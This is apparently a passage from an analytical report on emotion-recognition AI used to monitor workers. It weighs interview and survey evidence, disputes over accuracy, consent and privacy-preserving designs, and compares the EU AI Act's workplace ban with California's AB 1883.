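For each theme, Corvite and colleagues give the share of people with a marginalized identity. It was 71.7% among those who saw no benefit and 82.6% among those who hoped for more support with their health. Marginalized participants made up much of the sample and most of both groups, so these figures can't show that they expected less from the technology than other people did.

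The written answers and the comfort ratings come from the same survey project, so they should not count as two independent confirmations of the interviews.

### Later and independent surveys

In a newer survey, Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, healthcare, cars and children's toys (University of Michigan School of Information, *Feeling unheard*, 2025). Comfort was low in every setting, even healthcare, where it was highest. The university's summary supports the general finding of discomfort, but it gives no separate figure for the workplace, so it doesn't show how strongly people object to emotion AI there.

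The results by identity are more complicated than the summary's headline about marginalized voices suggests. According to the summary, minorities and people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable, yet people of color were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. This doesn't contradict the accounts of Pc6 and Pc7, because a person can be fairly comfortable with a technology in principle and still be harmed more by it in a particular job. But the groups most exposed to harm may not be the most opposed to the technology.

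Andalibi co-wrote the interview study and both surveys, so agreement from other researchers is especially useful. Roemmich and colleagues cite one such result, from a scenario survey about video analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Respondents were less comfortable with software that detected employees' moods to predict productivity than with the surveyed uses of video overall, and less willing to consent to it.

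### Does emotion AI make workers feel or perform worse?

People may be uncomfortable with a system that does them little harm, or get used to one that does a lot. To find out whether emotion AI worsens wellbeing, researchers would need to measure stress, sick leave, turnover or performance before and after an employer introduced it, and ideally compare the results with those from a similar workplace that didn't. Without a comparison, it is hard to separate the effects of the software from those of the job. Call centers, where three of the six aware participants may have faced the heaviest demands for cheerfulness, can be stressful with or without emotion AI.

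None of the interviews or surveys described here made that comparison. *My Boss the Computer* (2021), a cross-cultural analysis of future job seekers' attitudes, called the technology's impact on individuals at work "understudied." Two years later, Roemmich and colleagues still described its effects on workers as relatively unknown.

Andalibi sounds more certain in her 2025 article for Interactions, where she writes that workers report anxiety, distraction and reduced performance from emotional surveillance, and argues that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. She makes the point about performance while discussing the survey of 395 adults, who responded to hypothetical scenarios. Only 8.1% of them raised worse performance as a concern. The interviews with Pc3, Pc6 and Pc7 are better evidence for her claim about wellbeing, since all three described their own distress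 or exhaustion.

In the same article, Andalibi summarizes interviews with 14 US job seekers who had done hiring interviews that used emotion AI. They, too, described the strain of displaying emotions that felt unnatural in the hope that the software would read them well. The only thing they appreciated was being able to record their answers remotely and in their own time, which does not require emotion AI.

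These accounts show that emotion AI can distress the people subject to it, but not how often it does, how long the distress lasts, or whether some workers benefit. The sellers also need before-and-after evidence to support their claim that it improves wellbeing. A worker's hope that an alert would bring help doesn't show that help arrived.

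## Would consent, better accuracy, design changes or law prevent the harms?

### Consent

Of the six aware participants, only Pc3 mentioned his employer asking for consent. His call center wanted to use "camera tracking" to monitor workers' emotions and gave everyone a document to sign. Pc3 called this an "all-in-or-nothing" situation, because anyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign. He said one coworker had to leave because "they didn't sign the document on their own accord." It is unclear whether that person refused to sign or signed under pressure and then left. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that workers may experience a standard consent form as coercion, and that signing one should not count as agreement.

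One call center isn't enough to show how common this is, but employees have little choice wherever an employer can dismiss them for refusing. Andalibi quotes a participant in the survey of 395 adults who called employees' consent "largely illusory" given how much control employers already have.

A fairer consent procedure would let workers decline without penalty. Even then, someone who declined while the rest of the team agreed would stand out, and a manager might wonder what that person was hiding. Asking for consent does at least tell workers that the software exists, which some don't know now, but knowing about monitoring doesn't let them avoid it. In her 2025 article for Interactions, Andalibi writes that it is still unclear how anyone could ensure meaningful consent to emotion AI.

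### Can the software become accurate enough?

Pn5 feared that software would misread her face as other people do. More accurate software would help her, but researchers dispute how accurately anyone can infer feelings from faces and voices.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the best-known case against such inferences in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argued that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that the same facial movement can accompany different emotions. A scowl, for example, may mean anger or concentration. On this view, a better camera won't solve the problem, because the face alone often isn't enough to tell what someone feels.

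As Roemmich and colleagues describe it, *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, a 2022 paper by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, compared the output of automatic emotion recognition with workers' own reports of their emotions. The usual method, which picks out a person's dominant emotion, didn't match those reports well and missed nuances in how people express themselves at work. This undermines any claim that an employer can use the output instead of asking workers how they feel, though it doesn't prove that the software was wrong every time, since people can misjudge their own feelings.

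Doubts about the accuracy of emotion AI persisted in 2026. That April, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "an open question" in *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), their analysis of a workplace surveillance bill. The Decoder describes how Ellen Cushing, a writer for The Atlantic, ran MorphCast on herself during a meeting with her boss. It labeled her mostly "amused," "determined" and "interested," and occasionally "impatient." Those labels would fit almost any meeting, so they are hard to prove wrong.

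Neither of these is a test of accuracy, and AI has improved a lot since Kaur's study. A current system could combine a worker's face with her words, her voice and what happened earlier in the day, which might give it much more information than her face alone. So we can't tell from the older results how well today's products work.

Even when emotion AI labels an emotion correctly, an employer can misjudge its cause. Pn10, an insurance claims adjuster, pointed out that people at work may be upset by bad news about a relative, or by something as minor as the cancellation of a favorite TV character. He also described starting one week angry about his workload and ending it very happy because he had caught up. An employer that saw only his anger could draw the wrong conclusion.

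Errors may also affect some workers more than others. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi cite research that found racial bias in anger-detection software. They warn that an employer might act against a worker of color whom the software wrongly labeled as angry.

### Why accuracy would not end the harm

Andalibi argues that emotion AI harms workers whether or not it works, and that they feel watched in both cases. If the software doesn't work or is biased, workers are subject to scores that their employer wrongly trusts, and they have to put effort into not being misread. If it does work, they lose their privacy and still have to manage the emotions they show. Corvite and colleagues likewise argue that some harms would persist even if developers fixed both accuracy and bias.

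The argument is persuasive, but accuracy still matters. Roemmich and colleagues accept that better inferences could reduce some harms, such as damage to a worker's reputation. They add that highly accurate surveillance could make others worse.

The study's claim that emotion AI reaches workers' inner feelings is also in tension with Pc1's example. If she can fool the software by controlling her face, the software has not reached her inner feelings.

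One way to ease the tension is to treat accuracy as a matter of degree. Software might miss the irritation of someone who masks it well, yet catch it in a colleague who is tired or less practiced. Developers may also get better at detecting masked emotions, since many researchers are trying to train software to tell "fake" emotions from "genuine" ones. But emotion AI would then threaten workers' inner privacy to an uncertain degree. That is a weaker claim than the one Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi make, which is that it erodes this privacy "by definition and design."

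Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi reply that workers see the technology as reading their inner thoughts and emotions, and that this perception causes harm regardless of what the software can actually do. This applies to the harms that come from workers' own reactions, including Pc3's worry, Pc6's exhaustion, and the pressure Pc1 felt not to be angry, and to the damage to trust between workers and employers.

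The reply doesn't cover every harm. A worker who doesn't know the software exists can't be harmed by believing in it. A worker's belief also gives her employer no true information about her feelings, so it can't by itself show that the employer has reached the "inner jewel." Harms such as a lost promotion depend on what the manager believes. A manager who trusts a wrong score can do as much damage as one with a correct score, and telling workers that the software is unreliable wouldn't protect them from that manager.

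### Safer designs and refusal

Developers could instead limit what employers receive. Roemmich and colleagues discuss two techniques:

- **Differential privacy** adds random noise to data or statistics, so that nobody can say with confidence what any one person contributed.
- **Federated learning** trains a model across many separate devices that share updates to the model, so that the raw data does not have to go to a central server.

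"Emotion AI at Work" gives Microsoft's Viva, a workplace platform that produces insights about employees' wellbeing, as an example of design changes to protect privacy. After a backlash over privacy, Microsoft combined differential privacy with aggregation and the removal of identifying details. Employees could see their own data on a personal dashboard, while managers received only group results.

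Such a design would have helped Pc3's colleague, whose managers began to doubt them after a review that used emotion data. It would do less for Pn14, the immigration officer who feared that software would expose officers who disliked a new policy. A manager who learned that one office was unhappy could still pressure everyone in it. The design couldn't work for Pc6, because software has to analyze her individually to tell her to smile more.

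Federated learning changes how developers train a model, but an employer could still use the finished model to score a named worker and keep the score. The researchers warn that these techniques are no "silver bullet." They also suggest that companies add emotional harms to the privacy and ethical impact assessments they already carry out, which might at least make managers consider the harms before buying emotion AI.

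Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi see not adopting emotion AI as the only remedy for some harms. They call this critical refusal, a term from a 2020 paper by Patricia Garcia and colleagues. They reason that the monitoring itself causes worry and loss of autonomy, so rules about handling the data afterward cannot prevent these harms.

When Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi write about refusing emotion AI, they mainly mean refusal by employers. Refusing is riskier for a worker, who may lose her job, than for a company, which only gives up a product. But the company is also the one that expects to gain from the product, so appeals to refuse will probably work best on employers who already had doubts.

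Rejecting every use of emotion AI is also hard to defend. Pn5 thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents on her production line. The danger there is physical and immediate, and a system can alert the tired worker without adding the alert to a performance file. The researchers acknowledge that detecting fatigue may carry different risks from detecting anger.

The main objection is that employers may find other uses for the data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SmartCap, a headband sold for mine safety that measures brain waves to detect fatigue. The customer owns the data, which is stored in the cloud and used by a monitoring and reporting application. An employer could presumably use the same records to identify who tires most easily. A reasonable rule would allow fatigue alerts and forbid the employer from using the data for anything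 else. It makes more sense to refuse software that scores a call-center agent's cheerfulness, because no one's safety depends on the score.

### The gap in US law and the proposed right

In 2023, Roemmich and colleagues found that US federal law did not generally limit the surveillance of workers. Public employees had some constitutional protection against their employers. Other workers relied on varying state statutes and on lawsuits for invasion of privacy, neither of which covered emotional privacy. A few states restricted particular methods, such as video with sound, or particular data, such as biometrics. California had just extended its consumer privacy law to employees' data.

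Emotion data was also hard to classify. Lawyers could argue over whether an inferred mood is health information, biometric data, a thought or something else, and the classification might determine whether any statute applied.

The researchers proposed a legal right to emotional privacy and to freedom from emotional manipulation, possibly as a civil right. They modeled it on two proposals by legal scholars, Danielle Citron's "intimate privacy" and Neil Richards's "intellectual privacy." They did not draft a statute or say how courts should weigh the right against an employer's interests, which would matter in a case like Pn5's factory.

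Andalibi was more specific in her March 2025 article for Interactions. She wanted US regulators to treat emotion data as sensitive, whether a person states a feeling or software infers it, and even when nobody can identify the person. She again called for a civil right, and urged the United States to adopt a ban like the European Union's on emotion AI at work and in education, then extend it to settings such as healthcare.

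Her most unusual proposal is that the US Patent and Trademark Office require applicants to show how they tested their technology and on which populations. The office would also regulate audits and demand them before deployment, much as the Food and Drug Administration does. This could discourage some of the sweeping claims that Boyd and Andalibi found in patent applications. But a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. A company can sell software without one, so a regulator with power over sales or use would be better placed to enforce such tests.

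### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Andalibi's article says it took effect on August 1, 2024, but that is when the Act as a whole entered into force, according to a later amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

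The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they are not binding, so courts could disagree. In the Commission's view, "workplace" includes remote work and recruitment, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A call center may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its workers' emotions, though it may track its customers' emotions. It may also use emotion recognition for a worker's personal training, as long as the results don't reach HR or affect the person's job.

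The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The article that sets out the ban does not mention this limit. Biometric data includes faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm. The ban does not cover software that infers emotions from what someone writes.

The other limit is that the ban allows software to detect outward expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, as long as it does not infer what the worker feels. For example, the Commission does not consider it emotion recognition when a broadcaster counts how often its news presenters smile at the camera. But it warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude."

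The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy and tools that help workers with autism. It does not cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing, or software meant to detect burnout or depression. That rules out some of the benefits that participants in the survey of 395 adults hoped for, at least when the software uses biometric data. The safety exception applies to protecting life and health, not property. An employer may detect stress in someone operating dangerous machines, for instance, but may not use the data to judge performance. The ban does not cover fatigue detection, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

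Lawyers still disagree about exactly what the ban covers. The Commission thinks it covers inferring intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that neither the article nor its explanatory recital mentions intentions, and concludes that the ban is narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The disagreement could affect software that looks for employees who might endanger the company.

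Pingen (2025) reports in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### California's AB 1883

California enacted AB 1883 on September 30, 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), the law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous-system activity). It applies to private companies and to state and local government, including school districts. The ban is not limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover software that infers emotions from emails or computer use.

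The text of AB 1883 gives no start date. California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the following year, according to the legal summary *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so AB 1883 should apply from January 1, 2027.

The law exempts aircraft development and defense, space and national security work, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract. Its safety clause is less clear. The April version allowed safety tools only if they did not infer emotions. Under the final version, the ban does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. An employer might argue that this permits software that detects anger in order to prevent violence, though a worker could answer that such a reading would make the ban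 largely ineffective.

Penalties are up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation, so the total could be trivial or substantial depending on whether each tool, worker or analyzed call counts as one. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek court orders and punitive damages. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says employees can sue as well. The final text mentions employees recovering a penalty, but legislators removed the explicit right to sue that earlier versions contained.

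Supporters and opponents mostly argued about a broader bill. California's labor federation, which sponsored the bill, described emotion recognition at MetLife and Humana call centers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The software monitored whether agents sounded happy and receptive, and told supervisors which agents had received the most suggestions. This closely resembles what Pc6 described.

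Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, argued that a blanket ban would block legitimate uses, such as detecting shouting, calls for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behavior toward customers. They preferred limits on how employers use the results. Local governments feared that courts might apply the bill to ordinary security cameras and ID badges.

Legislators addressed many of these objections by removing the sections on facial recognition, gait and protected activity, and by excluding independent contractors. The objection to banning emotion recognition itself remained. That objection is strongest for emergencies, though the safety clause may already cover them, and weaker for customer service, where a manager can respond to what an agent said without software that infers how the agent felt.

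### Which of the study's cases would the laws reach?

All the participants worked in the United States, so the EU ban would not have protected them. The table applies each law hypothetically to their situations and to two other uses of emotion AI.

| Situation | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Pc1's district analyzes teachers' faces and voices | Yes | Yes |
| Pc3's call center analyzes webcam recordings | Yes, even with signed consent | Yes, even with signed consent |
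| Pc6's software tells her to sound perkier | Only if it infers emotion | Only if it infers emotion |
| Pc7's employer analyzes audio and video of aides | Yes, if it infers emotion | Yes, if it infers emotion |
| Pn5's factory detects fatigue | No | Probably not, unless it collects neural data |
| An employer infers emotions from emails | No, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| An employer infers emotions in job interviews | Yes | Apparently not |

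Neither law makes an exception for consent, which addresses Pc3's complaint. Both would also stop Pn13 from using emotion scores to build a case against an employee, though in the EU she could still use scores drawn from written text. AB 1883 probably wouldn't help Pn14, because a state generally can't regulate how the federal government manages its staff.

Pc6's case is the hardest because both laws restrict inferring emotion, and her employer could keep sending her prompts based only on pitch, speed and smiling. The laws therefore protect workers better from having their emotions inferred than from having to perform emotions.

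Enforcement will be difficult where employers don't disclose the software, because workers can't report what they don't know about. Inspectors would have to find it themselves, or learn of it from a vendor or a whistleblower.

There is no sign that the interview study shaped either law. The European Commission doesn't cite it in its guidance on emotion recognition, nor does the California committee in its April analysis. The Commission does credit its call-center example to Boyd and Andalibi's patent study, but it wrote the guidance after the EU had adopted the ban.
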